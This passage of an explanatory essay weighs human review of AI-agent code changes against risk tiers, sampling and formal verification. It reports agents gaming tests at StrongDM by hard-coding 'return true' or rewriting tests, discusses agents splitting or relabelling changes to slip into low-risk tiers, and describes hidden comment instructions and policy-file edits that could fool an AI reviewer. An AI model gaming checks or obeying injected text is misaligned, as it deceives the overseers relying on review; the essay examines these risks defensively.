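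At 400 lines an hour, 61 lines take about nine minutes, close to the length of GitHub's routine. Someone who reads for two hours, a quarter of an eight-hour day, gets through 800 lines, or about 13 changes. The 30,000 changes contain 1.83 million lines, so reading them all would take about 2,300 people two hours each.

The borrowed size matters a great deal because medians differ widely between projects. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) lists older medians of 24 lines at Google, 44 at the chip maker AMD and 78 for Chrome. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) found recent medians of only 19 added lines in vLLM and 22 in SGLang, two open-source programs for running language models. But a few very large changes can raise the mean well above the median. The agent's pull requests at Bloomberg had a median of 37 lines and a mean of 58. If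 the same ratio held here, the mean would be about 95 lines.

| Lines per change | Lines read per hour | People needed for 30,000 changes a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | 750 |
| 61 | 400 | about 2,300 |
| 95 | 400 | about 3,600 |
| 61 | 150 | 6,100 |

Reading is also only part of the work. According to a Google figure cited in *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), an average change takes its author about 60 minutes of active work between sending it for review and submitting it. Agents can do some of this, such as making the edits a reviewer requests, but LLVM's rule still requires the contributor to read the new version.

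### The objection that the rule cannot scale

Companies with very large numbers of changes have concluded that people cannot read them all. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) says that relying on people to read most changes "does not scale". Over a year, the number of changes per developer at Meta rose 51%, and the number of lines in each change submitted by a person roughly doubled. Together, these increases would roughly triple the amount of code to read per developer. The share of changes reviewed within a day fell. Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* reports that human review limited how fast the team could move, and that the company now reserves it for regulated or critical code. Anthropic sells AI review, so it has a commercial interest in this view, but Meta's figures support its account.

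The rule could still be workable at smaller organisations. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes another large company with tens of thousands of pull requests a day, but few organisations work at that scale. At Honeycomb, where merges on the busiest weekdays rose to about 74, six people could read them all in two hours if each change had 61 lines. The developers in He's study each opened about 44 pull requests a month, or roughly two per working day. If they shared the reading equally, each would spend about 20 minutes a day on it. Even if larger changes doubled or tripled that time, a team could still manage it.

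When agents produce changes faster than people can read them, those who want every change understood would slow the agents down. Ten developers who each read for two hours a day can cover about 130 changes of 61 lines. If their agents open 200 changes a day, the backlog grows by 70 a day, or 350 in a working week. A cap on open pull requests makes the agents wait, and the team chooses which 130 changes it wants most each day.

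A cap means giving up the other 70 changes. Some would have been trivial, but others might have fixed security holes or delivered something a customer was waiting for, and a competitor without a cap can ship more. A cap can also encourage developers to put more into each pull request, so it needs a size limit too.

Requiring a person to understand every change is easier to justify when a mistake would be hard to notice later. Suppose researchers use an agent to write an experiment that tests a safeguard for an AI system. A fault in the scoring code could make a weak safeguard look effective without causing any test to fail. The researchers might not look for the fault, because they got the result they hoped for. Their company could then rely on the safeguard when deciding whether to release the system. A mistake in the shop's shipping charges would be easier to notice, because customers would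 eventually complain.

### Whether people who stop reading lose the ability

Another argument for slowing agents is that people who stop reading code will eventually be unable to oversee it. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) describe how this might happen. They collected 38,709 blog articles and Reddit threads, used language models to label the claims in a sample of 3,100, and built a causal diagram with 26 factors and 67 links between them.

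According to one theory, reviewers read less deeply as the volume of code grows. This creates comprehension debt, a gap between the code a team has and the code its members understand. The gap makes the next review harder, so the reviewer learns even less from it. Developers also spend less time writing code, which weakens the skills they need to judge other people's code. Even careful reviewers don't learn how the code works if they examine only its intent and overall design, which one practitioner compared to tasting a dish without reviewing the recipe.

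The diagram is a set of hypotheses, and Agarwal and colleagues present the theory as untested. The diagram's sources are opinions, many from early adopters or companies with something to sell, and some may be AI-written.

Other researchers call a similar loss cognitive debt, a term He and colleagues credit to Storey. They cite work suggesting that AI-written code weakens developers' understanding and sense of ownership, but also a controlled experiment in which developers who took over code written with AI help found it no harder to maintain. That result is reassuring about the code, but it does not show whether the original team still understood its own system.

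In January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported on an Anthropic trial in which 52 mostly junior developers learned an unfamiliar Python library, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a quiz afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about debugging. The assisted group did not finish significantly faster. Participants who used the assistant to understand the code tended to score better than those who had it do the work.

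The trial shows that people can complete a programming task without learning much about the code. It covered one short session with new material, so it can't show whether an experienced reviewer gets worse at reviewing after a year of approving changes without reading them. Bainbridge's argument about plant operators makes such a decline plausible, but there is much better evidence that people lose their knowledge of a particular system than that they lose the general skill of reading code.

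Losing familiarity with a system is a serious problem because the engineer on call needs more than general programming skill to repair it. However, developers might stay familiar with the system by reading only some of its changes carefully. The evidence on skill therefore supports reading changes regularly and attentively, but it does not establish that a person must read every one.

### What review costs open-source maintainers

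Open-source maintainers are often volunteers and cannot control how many strangers run agents on their project, whereas a company can pay people to review or tell its developers to submit less. Osmani describes how the maintainers of the programming language OCaml rejected an AI-generated pull request of 13,000 lines. Nobody had time to review the code, though it was not necessarily bad. At 800 lines a day, one person would have needed more than three working weeks.

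In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 78% of respondents reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. A quarter called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a major problem. Some resented being used to debug code that the submitter had not checked, spending an hour for every ten minutes the submitter saved. Rahman and colleagues call this transferred work "reviewability debt".

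Requiring contributors to understand their code gives some of the work back to them, but maintainers still have to check whether they understand it. In the survey, 56% of respondents wanted suspected drive-by contributors, who submit one change and leave, to show that they understand their change before anyone reviews it. Respondents gave much more weight to how newcomers reacted to feedback than to their GitHub profiles, but writing that feedback takes time, and the contributor may never reply.

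Many projects therefore refuse changes early. The policies studied by Hora and colleagues contain 188 measures against low-quality AI submissions. Nearly half allow maintainers to close a pull request with little or no review, and another fifth allow them to ban the contributor. The terminal program Ghostty publishes a list, which other projects can use, of people who have submitted bad AI-generated work. PocketBase, a database project, temporarily accepted pull requests only from existing collaborators.

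These measures save reviewers time but disadvantage newcomers. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 projects in which the merge rate for one-time contributors' pull requests fell 18% below its expected level. Some of their own respondents had also stopped writing long explanations in response to submissions that looked like unedited AI output. Newcomers learn a project's code partly from such explanations, so a project that stops providing them may later have fewer people able to review.

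## The view that people should check risky changes and a sample of the rest

If a company has more changes than its developers can read, it can choose which ones people read instead of slowing its agents down. On this view, people should read the changes that could do the most harm, automated checks should approve the rest, and people should later read a sample of what those checks approved.

This view is based on the value of reading a change, which is roughly the chance that the change is bad, times the chance that the reader notices, times the cost of the damage. Suppose two changes at the online shop each have a 1% chance of being bad, and the reviewer notices half of bad changes. If a mistake in a help page would cost the shop $100, reading the change saves 50 cents on average. If a mistake in the payment code would cost $100,000, reading that change saves $500 on average. At $100 an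 hour, the nine minutes a developer spends reading either change cost $15, so only the payment change is worth reading. All three inputs are guesses, though, and the calculation leaves out what the reader learns about the code.

Supporters also think that people review less carefully when they have to approve everything. *Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business AWS, warns that sending every agent action to a person produces "rubber-stamp approvals". In April 2026 the web hosting company Vercel described such a pattern in its largest repository, which holds its marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and dashboards. According to Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, people had approved over half of the pull requests without comment and 18% in under five minutes, though that can be long enough for a small change.

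### Sorting the changes

The simplest way to sort changes is by the files they touch. Vercel always requires human review for changes to files with a designated owner and for any pull request that changes 100 files or more. A language model labels all other pull requests high or low risk. Changes to login, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure count as high risk. Styling, tests, documentation, refactoring and features whose flag is off count as low risk. The model must quote lines from the diff before it gives a label, so that the label is based on the code rather than the title.

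Vercel tuned the model to prefer "high" because a wrong "low" lets a risky change merge unread, while a wrong "high" causes only an unnecessary review. Vercel reports that the model labels 92% of security changes and 0.2% of styling changes "high". The other 8% of security changes are labeled "low", and only the file and size rules can still send them to a person.

Other teams use a points system. The design company ZURB describes an agent that scores each pull request on its size, how far a mistake could spread, how easily the team could reverse it, its effects on data, security and operations, and whether the tests ran. The agent approves anything under 24 points, and a person reviews anything over 64.

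The score should include reversibility as a separate factor. If the shop changes the colour of a button, a revert restores the old colour within minutes, but reverting a script that has deleted old orders does not bring the orders back. The script belongs in a higher tier even if it is short and has good tests.

A company with enough history can also predict risk from past incidents. Meta's Diff Risk Score is a machine-learning model that estimates how likely a change is to cause a production incident. The company first used it during code freezes, periods when it blocks most changes to avoid outages. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Adams et al., 2024) describes a system in which a developer whose change scored too high could rework it, wait for the freeze to end or ask a manager for an exception. The paper gives the example of a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those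 that cause incidents. That is six times as many as flagging 10% at random would catch, but the other 40% are among the changes that aren't flagged.

*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a study at Amazon's Prime Video, tested whether deployment risk can be predicted from the code change alone, because new projects have no incident history. The intended system would flag risky changes for an engineer to review but would not block them.

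### Setting the checks and adjusting them

The Claude Code team has published examples of the changes its classifier puts in each of three risk tiers, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, a Japanese summary of the team's account. Documentation, wording, internal features and additions behind a flag are low risk and need no human approval once they pass the automated reviews. Ordinary product changes need approval from one person, as do changes to caching, the automatic updater and the system prompt (the model's standing instructions). The riskiest code needs approval from two people. A second classifier can still send a change to a person when its tier does not require one.

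Meta's RADAR system treats changes differently depending on where they come from. Some tools make the same mechanical edit everywhere, such as renaming a function, and engineers approve the tool once instead of each edit. Meta's coding agent works from a saved set of instructions for each type of task, called a runbook. According to Adams and colleagues, a runbook qualifies for automatic merging only after 60 days with no production incidents and few reverts. Its changes must then pass fixed rules, a risk score check and an AI review. Each runbook has a daily limit, from 10 to 2,000 changes. Approved changes wait for a set time, during which a person can reject them. For changes that people wrote, the default risk threshold admits only the safest 5%.

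The team should log every automated approval with the reasons for it. Clinton writes that Anthropic records the signals and reasoning behind each approval, and that people review a sample weighted toward riskier changes. Intercom, which makes customer service software, says in *AI is approving our pull requests* that it logs the review comments, the decision, the test results and the merge. It consulted its auditors before expanding the system. A logged reason can be plausible even when the decision is wrong, so people still have to compare it with the code.

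Teams should adjust the tiers based on what the sample and later incidents reveal. Cat Wu of the Claude Code team told Willison that people reviewed everything at first. The team stopped requiring human review for particular files once automated review was catching all the issues there, a process that took more than six months. When a pull request causes an incident, the team adds it to a test set for later versions of the automated reviewer. The team also watches its revert and incident rates. According to @IT, it can't yet tighten approvals automatically when those rates rise, and its engineers want that ability before they allow more merges without human review.

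### Trial runs

Before a team lets an automated approver approve changes, it can run it in observe-only mode, where the approver records what it would have approved while people still make the decisions. Vercel labelled pull requests this way while it spent about three weeks adjusting the model's instructions. It then had the agent post its reasons on each pull request, with a link for reporting mistakes, before letting it approve anything. The company also decided beforehand to stop if reverts or rollbacks rose above three times their usual rate, or if the team turned against the system.

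Claude Ship's observe-only mode similarly lets a team test its approval policy, which is a plain-language file in the repository. Help Net Security reports that the policy can draw on the findings of Anthropic's AI reviewer or on classifiers that the team describes in ordinary sentences. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic advises starting with one repository, and ITPro quotes the company's warning that the service "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues".

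A high rate of agreement between the agent and human reviewers means little if both approve nearly everything. If each approves 95% of changes, they will agree about 90% of the time even if neither can tell good changes from bad ones. The informative cases are changes the agent would have approved but a person refused, and changes both approved that later failed.

Such cases may be rare, so a team can add bad changes of its own. According to Clinton, Anthropic's security team tries to get malicious changes past new AI reviewers. These reviewers start in "shadow mode", where a person must approve their comments until the team trusts them.

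### What the companies report

The companies that run these systems supply nearly all the figures about them, and none of these companies randomly assigned changes to a person or a machine for review.

At Vercel, 58% of pull requests in the repository now merge without a human reviewer, and the average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9. The company counted 671 low-risk changes that skipped review, and nobody reverted any of them. Among 513 low-risk changes that people reviewed anyway, there were two reverts, or 0.39%. Those reviews were voluntary, so developers may have sought them for changes they felt less sure about. Even if the unreviewed changes had the same 0.39% revert rate, there would be about a 7% chance of seeing no reverts among 671. The result is good evidence that unreviewed low-risk changes are rarely reverted, but not that skipping review makes reverts rarer. The revert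 counts also leave out any faults that nobody noticed.

If reviewers' attention is scarce, they should review risky changes better when they have fewer changes to read. Vercel's evidence on this is mixed. Each reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over 5. The share of high-risk changes on which reviewers raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%, but the share they rubber-stamped fell only from 12.4% to 11.9%. During the experiment, one change was rolled back after it caused an incident. The classifier had labelled it high risk, and a person had approved it.

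Intercom reports that AI approves just over 19% of its pull requests with no human reviewer. None of the little over 100 pull requests in its pilot were reverted, but a sample that small is compatible with a true revert rate of up to about 3%. Intercom also reports that its teams reverted 0.53% of AI-written server code and 5.39% of human-written server code. These rates are grouped by who wrote the code, so they don't measure the effect of AI approval, and people may have kept the harder tasks. Downtime from breaking code changes fell 35% over nine months while deployments doubled, but Intercom was changing much else about its engineering in that period.

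Meta's numbers are the largest. RADAR has reviewed over 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. Adams and colleagues report that the changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. Much of that gap must come from selection, because RADAR is designed to take the safest changes. If the riskiest 10% of changes cause 60% of incidents, then even without review, a change in that group is about 13 times as likely to cause an incident as a change in the other 90%. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not causal. They also report that safety held steady when Meta relaxed the risk threshold for some automated changes from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, but they do not give incident rates for before and after.

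Merged pull requests on the Claude Code team more than doubled between June and September, while the share that the team reverted fell by over 40%. The Tech Portal notes that these figures are Anthropic's own. If merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would still have risen by 20%, and users are affected by the number of bad changes rather than the share. The figures also cover all of the team's changes, including those that one or two people approved.

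### How many approvals to sample

Reverts and incidents reveal only the faults that cause visible trouble. To find the others, somebody has to read some of the changes that no person approved.

Suppose 0.5% of automated approvals are bad. The chance that a randomly chosen approval is good is 0.995, so the chance that *n* of them are all good is 0.995ⁿ. For the sample to have a 95% chance of including at least one bad approval, 0.995ⁿ must be 5% or less, so the team must check at least 598 approvals.

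This assumes that readers recognise every bad change in the sample. If they recognise only half, each check has a 0.25% chance of exposing a bad approval, and the team needs 1,197 checks. The table also gives reading time, assuming 61 lines per change and 400 lines an hour, as in the earlier estimate for reading every change.

| Share of bad changes readers recognise | Checks for a 95% chance of exposing one | Hours of reading |
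|---|---|---|
| 100% | 598 | 91 |
| 70% | 855 | 130 |
| 55% | 1,088 | 166 |
| 50% | 1,197 | 183 |
| 40% | 1,497 | 228 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on how many changes the company merges, which favours large companies. At 30,000 merges a day, 1,197 checks are 4% of one day's changes. Vercel's repository receives about 400 pull requests a week, of which about 230 merge without a person, so the team would have to read all 230 each week for five weeks to make 1,197 checks, or one in ten for a year. A small team learns slowly from its sample, but it needs one less because its developers could read most of the changes.

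Sampling also removes few faults. If a company approves 15,000 changes automatically in a day and 0.5% are bad, it has merged 75 bad changes. A sample of 598 contains about three of them. Sampling is useful because the team can learn which kinds of change it has put in the wrong tier, so that the next 15,000 approvals contain fewer mistakes.

Weighting the sample toward riskier changes, as Anthropic does, finds more faults per hour. Suppose 50 of 10,000 approved changes are bad, and 30 of those 50 are among the 1,000 changes that scored closest to the next risk tier. A random sample of 598 changes would contain about 3 bad ones, while a sample of 400 from those 1,000 and 198 from the rest would contain about 12. However, some of the sample should stay random, because a risk classifier's worst errors are dangerous changes that it scored as very safe, and a sample weighted by the classifier's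 own scores will mostly miss them.

### Measuring the readers with planted faults

A team can't tell from the sample alone what share of bad changes its readers recognise, because nobody knows how many they missed. It can estimate that share by deliberately inserting known defects, called planted faults. If the team plants 40 and the readers find 22, the estimated recognition rate is 55%. The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 40), or 15 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 40% and 70%. To halve the margin, the team would need 160 planted faults.

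The team can use the estimate to correct its count. If readers find three bad changes in a sample of 1,197 and recognise 55% of those they see, the sample probably contained five or six, a rate of nearly 0.5%. This rate is still rough, because a count as low as three varies a lot by chance.

Airports test X-ray screeners in a similar way. Software inserts a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then tells the screener that the threat was artificial. This gives the screener feedback and lets the airport measure the detection rate for threats that screeners almost never meet in reality. The detection rate is the main benefit, since inserted targets did not outperform a second reader in the breast-screening comparison.

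Code has an advantage over luggage here because people read the sample after the merge. The team can add the faulty changes to the reading list alone, so the faults never enter the shared code. Planting faults in live pull requests is more dangerous because auto-merge could ship one the reader missed.

How well a test measures reviewers depends on the faults it uses. A reviewer may find every missing semicolon but overlook a discount that is applied twice. Past changes that caused incidents are better test material. According to @IT, the Claude Code team keeps a collection of these changes and uses it to test its AI reviewer every day. Engineers who know the code first confirm each bug and its location. The same changes could test people who had not seen them before.

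One large test with planted dangers suggests the score would be low. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid professional testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands that a coding agent asked permission to run, while an automated classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic ran the test to support its decision to make the classifier the default. Approving a command is also quicker and more repetitive than reading a diff, so the rate may not apply to diff review. If it did, the team in the example would need about 4,400 checks instead of 598.

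### Small changes that do great harm

One objection is that small, ordinary-looking changes can be critical. If the shop's shipping threshold is in a general settings file, a rule that protects the payment files will not cover the one-character repair. Intercom found a real example when it tested its AI reviewer on old pull requests. The reviewer flagged a one-line change to page text. The engineers first thought the flag was a false alarm, but the new text contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code. A scheme that put all text changes in the lowest tier and skipped the AI review would have missed the contradiction.

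Both Vercel and the Claude Code team treat some new code as low risk because a feature flag keeps it away from users. Turning on the flag may then be a one-line change that makes all the code behind it live. That change should get the tier that the whole feature would have had without the flag.

When people review only some changes, they also share less knowledge of the code. @IT reports that nobody on the Claude Code team has a complete picture of the program, and that the team thinks nobody needs one because Claude can write an explanation of any part in minutes. At Vercel, people still chose to review 43% of the low-risk changes, partly to share knowledge, and left no comment on 70% of those they reviewed.

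### Authors who learn to fit the low tier

Once a low risk score means a faster merge, developers have a reason to aim for one. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* reports that Meta's interface for code freezes showed developers their score, the reasons for it and how to lower it. This helps when they respond by adding tests or making the change smaller. Intercom's approver refuses large pull requests to encourage smaller ones. But a developer can also split a risky change into several that each look harmless, move sensitive code to a file that no rule protects, or call a new feature a refactoring. A coding agent told to get its work merged could do the same.

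Teams can easily block some of this. A template from the coding tool company Cursor tells its agent to repeat the risk assessment when a pull request changes after approval, and to withdraw the approval if the risk has risen. A team can also score related pull requests from one author together. The random part of the sample also helps because authors cannot know which of their changes somebody will read. If the share of changes in the low tier jumps soon after the rules take effect, the team should read more of the changes just below the cut-off.

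Outsiders may try to deceive the classifier, for example by hiding instructions to it in a code comment. Vercel strips out invisible characters, never automatically approves pull requests from first-time contributors, and gives the model no tools and only two possible answers. The company describes the worst outcome as the automatic approval of one low-risk pull request. But an attacker would try to get a high-risk pull request labeled low-risk, and then only the rules that do not depend on the model could prevent its automatic approval.

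### Who controls the policy

The policy file that sets Claude Ship's tiers is in the same repository as the code it governs, so a pull request can edit it. Adding one sentence, such as "changes to checkout pages are routine", would remove the human check from every later change of that kind. Since the file is written in plain language, a poor classifier might label the edit as documentation and put it in the lowest tier.

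The file therefore needs a human owner, and the platform should require that owner's approval for any change to it. AWS puts changes to an agent's guardrails in the highest of its three tiers, where both a technical lead and a business owner must approve them. The same protection should cover the classifier's instructions, the list of files with owners and the script that draws the sample. Clinton describes an agent that asked another agent to push a fix, and concludes that limits should apply to what an agent can access, not only to its instructions.

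A change's tier can also shift without any edit to the policy, because a new version of the model may apply the same policy differently. Wu told Willison that the Claude Code team runs its whole test set on a new model before switching. An owner can test the policy in a similar way by running the new version on a few hundred old pull requests, including every one that caused an incident, and reading each one whose tier has changed.

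## The view that machines should verify code and people should specify it

Some programmers think machines now check most code better than people do. They want people to decide what the software must do and machines to verify that the code does it. Programmers who sort changes by risk still think the best check is to have a person read the code, and they ration that reading because it is scarce.

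### Monperrus's case against mandatory review

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that coding agents have made human review redundant for most changes. Monperrus, a software researcher at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, starts from four goals of review that earlier research at Microsoft identified: finding defects, enforcing style, passing on knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes to the code. He claims that agents can serve all four at lower cost. A person reads the diff, but an agent can also read the whole file, the tests, the history of each function and the documentation. It can enforce naming rules and explain a change to anyone who asks. Monperrus makes no separate argument about team awareness, and explanations on request do little for it, because an engineer who doesn't know that the shop changed its shipping rule has no reason to ask about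 it.

He also says that letting agents write code while people remain the mandatory reviewers is a dead end. Agents can produce hundreds of plausible lines with errors that are hard to see in a diff, so people approve the change because it looks right and the tests pass, and their approval gives false assurance. Like Meta's engineers, he adds that human review does not scale. His source for the claim that people rubber-stamp changes is a 2015 paper about Microsoft, which is older than coding agents and so can't show how people review agents' code.

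Monperrus's remaining claim is that human review of routine changes already takes more time than it is worth. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, or roughly 50 to 70 minutes of an eight-hour day, and changes often wait more than a day for useful comments. He reasons that the work and the delay stay the same while improving agents leave fewer faults for people to find. He doesn't estimate how many faults only people catch or how much damage those faults do. If a payment fault costs the shop $100,000 and a review costs $15, as in the earlier example, one missed fault costs as much as about 6,700 reviews.

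Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person is legally answerable. People would also step in when an agent reports uncertainty, or when a change depends on requirements that no agent has been given. In practice, this is close to using risk tiers, but with many more changes in the lowest tier. The Claude Code team requires one person to approve ordinary product changes, whereas Monperrus would let agents approve most new features and bug fixes.

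He answers several objections. An agent may approve a faulty change without showing doubt, so he proposes that several independent agents must agree and that reviewing agents should learn to abstain. He recommends specialised security models for faults that both an AI author and an AI reviewer are prone to miss. He concedes that nobody has a complete defence against instructions hidden in a pull request to manipulate the reviewing agent.

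Other critics say that only people can judge whether a change suits the system's long-term design, or whether it is ethical. Monperrus replies that reviewers of single changes rarely make these judgments, and that such questions belong in design documents, requirements and monitoring after release. That works if somebody raises the questions there. If an agent adds a line that records customers' locations, and no requirement mentions location data, the diff may be the only place to notice it before release.

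Monperrus presents no new experiment. His main evidence is SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair real problems from open-source projects and the best ones now succeed more than 80% of the time. Models have improved since he wrote, so he has probably not overstated what agents can do. But SWE-bench doesn't measure how many bad changes they would approve as reviewers. An agent in the test is given a description of a problem and succeeds if its repair passes the project's tests, while a reviewer has to find out whether anything is wrong with a change that looks finished.

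### How teams ship code that nobody reads

Some teams already work without human review. In *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, Osmani (2026) uses the term "dark factory" for a system that ships code no person has read and only other machines have checked. The name comes from factories such as those of the Japanese company FANUC, where robots have worked with the lights off since 2001. Willison (2026) credits Dan Shapiro with applying the term to programming, where it describes the level of AI adoption at which nobody looks at the agents' code.

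The best-known first-hand account is *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), which describes a team that McCarthy and two colleagues founded in July 2025 at StrongDM, a security software company. The team's rules forbid people from writing or reviewing code. At first the agents made little progress. When the team added tests, the agents took shortcuts, such as writing `return true` to pass a narrow test without doing the work. An agent could also rewrite a test to match faulty code, because the tests were stored with the code.

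In response, the team wrote scenarios, which describe what a user does and what should happen, and often stored them outside the codebase. AI researchers similarly hold back part of their data to check whether a model works on examples it wasn't trained on. At the online shop, the specification given to the author agent might say that orders of 50 dollars or more ship free. A hidden scenario would then have a customer check out with a basket of exactly 50 dollars. An agent that hasn't seen this scenario can't write code just to pass it. The protection weakens if the agent gets a detailed report of every failure, because after enough rounds it has effectively seen the scenarios.

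StrongDM's software depends on other companies' services, so the team built imitations of six of them, including Slack and Google Docs. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these imitations without hitting usage limits or damaging real accounts. A language model judges the results, and the team measures "satisfaction", the share of runs that would probably satisfy the user. A high average can hide a serious fault. If the shop runs 50 scenarios 20 times each and 98% of runs succeed, the 20 failures could be spread across many scenarios, or they could be all 20 attempts to get a refund.

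Monperrus recommends that a second agent, independent of the author, review the code. Teams can also use property-based tests, which check a general rule on many generated inputs instead of one chosen example. One rule for the shop is that adding an item to the basket never raises the shipping charge. Testing this rule would expose a reversed comparison, but not the original fault at exactly 50 dollars. A stricter rule, that shipping is free exactly when the total is at least 50 dollars, would expose that fault only if the test included a total of 50.00. A random draw of 1,000 totals between one cent and 100 dollars has only about a 10% chance of including it, so someone has to set the test to try values near the threshold.

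Agents can suggest such rules themselves. Anthropic ran an agent on over 100 popular Python packages. The agent inferred properties from the code and its documentation, then looked for inputs that broke them. It found a real bug in the numerical library NumPy, but its proposed fix was wrong, and people traced the actual cause.

People in these teams judge what the software does. In *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates*, Osmani wants them to decide the product's purpose and design before the agents start, and to review evidence such as test results and browser checks afterwards. Thorough checking is slower than the "instantaneous" agent reviews that Monperrus describes. In Osmani's small demonstration, a feature that passed every check took 7 minutes, and one that was rejected twice and needed a human decision took 56 minutes.

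McCarthy's account shows that a team can work this way, but not how good the software is, because he gives no figures for faults that reached customers. Dex Horthy co-founded HumanLayer, which makes tools for such factories. According to Osmani, Horthy ran a fully automated factory for about four months without anyone reading the code, and it ended in a major failure that took painstaking manual debugging to trace. This is a single case, and a team that reads its code can have a bad failure too, but nobody at HumanLayer knew the code when they needed to.

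Osmani concludes that a task can run without human review only if its check is easy to run, frequent and hard to fake, and would still have people read changes to login, billing and public interfaces. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's approach upends the way people assign responsibility for software, and that existing regulation is not ready for it.

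### A wrong program that meets its specification

Verification compares a program with its specification, so a program can pass and still be wrong. Suppose the shop wants a function that takes a price and a discount percentage and returns the reduced price. Its specification requires that the result is never below zero and never above the original price. An agent could write this:

```
def discounted_price(price, percent):
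    return 0
```

Zero is neither negative nor above any real price, so the function meets the specification for every possible input, even though it makes everything in the shop free.

A better specification requires the result to equal the price × (1 − percent ÷ 100). The function above now fails, and a correct one returns $70 for a $100 price and a 30% discount. But if a customer enters two 30% vouchers, the checkout may call the function twice and charge $49. Each call meets the specification, which doesn't cover combining vouchers because nobody thought of it.

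Formal specifications, written in a logical language that a machine can check, can fail less visibly. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from research on AI systems that translate mathematics into the proof language Lean. Researchers gave one system the false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 5 × 9 = 45. The system's translation made *x* a natural number, but the powers of three are then 1, 3, 9 and so on, never 5. In logic, any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable.

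Such errors are common. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which 89.5% of an agent's graduate-level Lean statements compiled, but only 60.5% faithfully expressed the intended meaning. In another test, models describing existing systems in a formal language scored almost 100% on syntax but about 46% on matching the actual code. When asked to describe the program Etcd, Claude essentially reproduced a specification from a research paper's appendix. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in showing that formal verification needs experts, but other researchers produced these results.

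### What a machine-checked proof adds

A test runs a program on particular inputs. A machine-checked proof shows that a stated property holds for every input in a stated range, and a small program called a proof checker verifies each logical step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review the code. The checker rejects an invalid proof and the AI has to try again, so nobody needs to read the proof, however long it is.

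The largest demonstration so far is Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a collaboration with the verification company Theorem. It covered 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that searches programs for crashes by fuzzing, or feeding them huge numbers of generated inputs. Each fuzz test already had an expected outcome, which was that the program would not crash. Claude turned this into a formal property and wrote a proof of it, which the proof checker Rocq verified.

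EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the exact property. The compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error (such as writing outside the memory set aside for some data) or a failed assertion. The guarantee holds under these conditions:

- The program starts from one of 239 fuzz-test entry points, so the proof may not cover other ways of using the library.
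- The input is smaller than 64 MB.
- The program is a single-threaded, static binary, meaning that it does one thing at a time and includes all the code it needs.
- It runs on RISC-V, a type of processor, with a fixed amount of memory.
- Linux behaves as the researchers' model of it does.

Within those limits, a proof does much more than testing can. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no computer could try them all. RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* lists bugs that the work uncovered and that years of fuzzing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of almost 64 MB and over 2 GB of memory. Claude fixed bugs it found and proved the fixed versions, so some proofs do not apply to the code people were already using. Claude could not prove some other programs, and Anthropic published the specifications for those.

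Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, calls formal verification the long-standing gold standard for correct software, though too expensive for almost everyone. Anthropic's verification work took a few weeks. But the property it proved is modest, and software can satisfy it while still behaving incorrectly. For example, an image decoder could turn every photograph upside down, or a shop's software could charge shipping only on large orders.

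A proof about a RISC-V binary does not automatically cover an x86 version of the same library, because a compiler produces different instructions for each processor. Leip (2026) points out in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that x86 processors are much more widely used than RISC-V and harder to model. Leip's team has published a proof covering a complete x86 program running on Linux, so this limit may not last.

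Researchers have also proved properties more specific than the absence of crashes. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind verified the encryption library of the messaging app Signal, in the compiled form that runs on Arm processors. One proved property is forward secrecy, which means that somebody who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. People guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and other agents then wrote the proofs on their own.

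The proofs are about 6.5 million lines long and depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a description of how the processor works. At the earlier rate of 400 lines an hour, a person would need 65 hours to read the trusted part and 16,250 hours to read the proofs. Formal specifications are probably slower to read than ordinary code, but even at 40 lines an hour the trusted part would take 650 hours, which a small team could manage.

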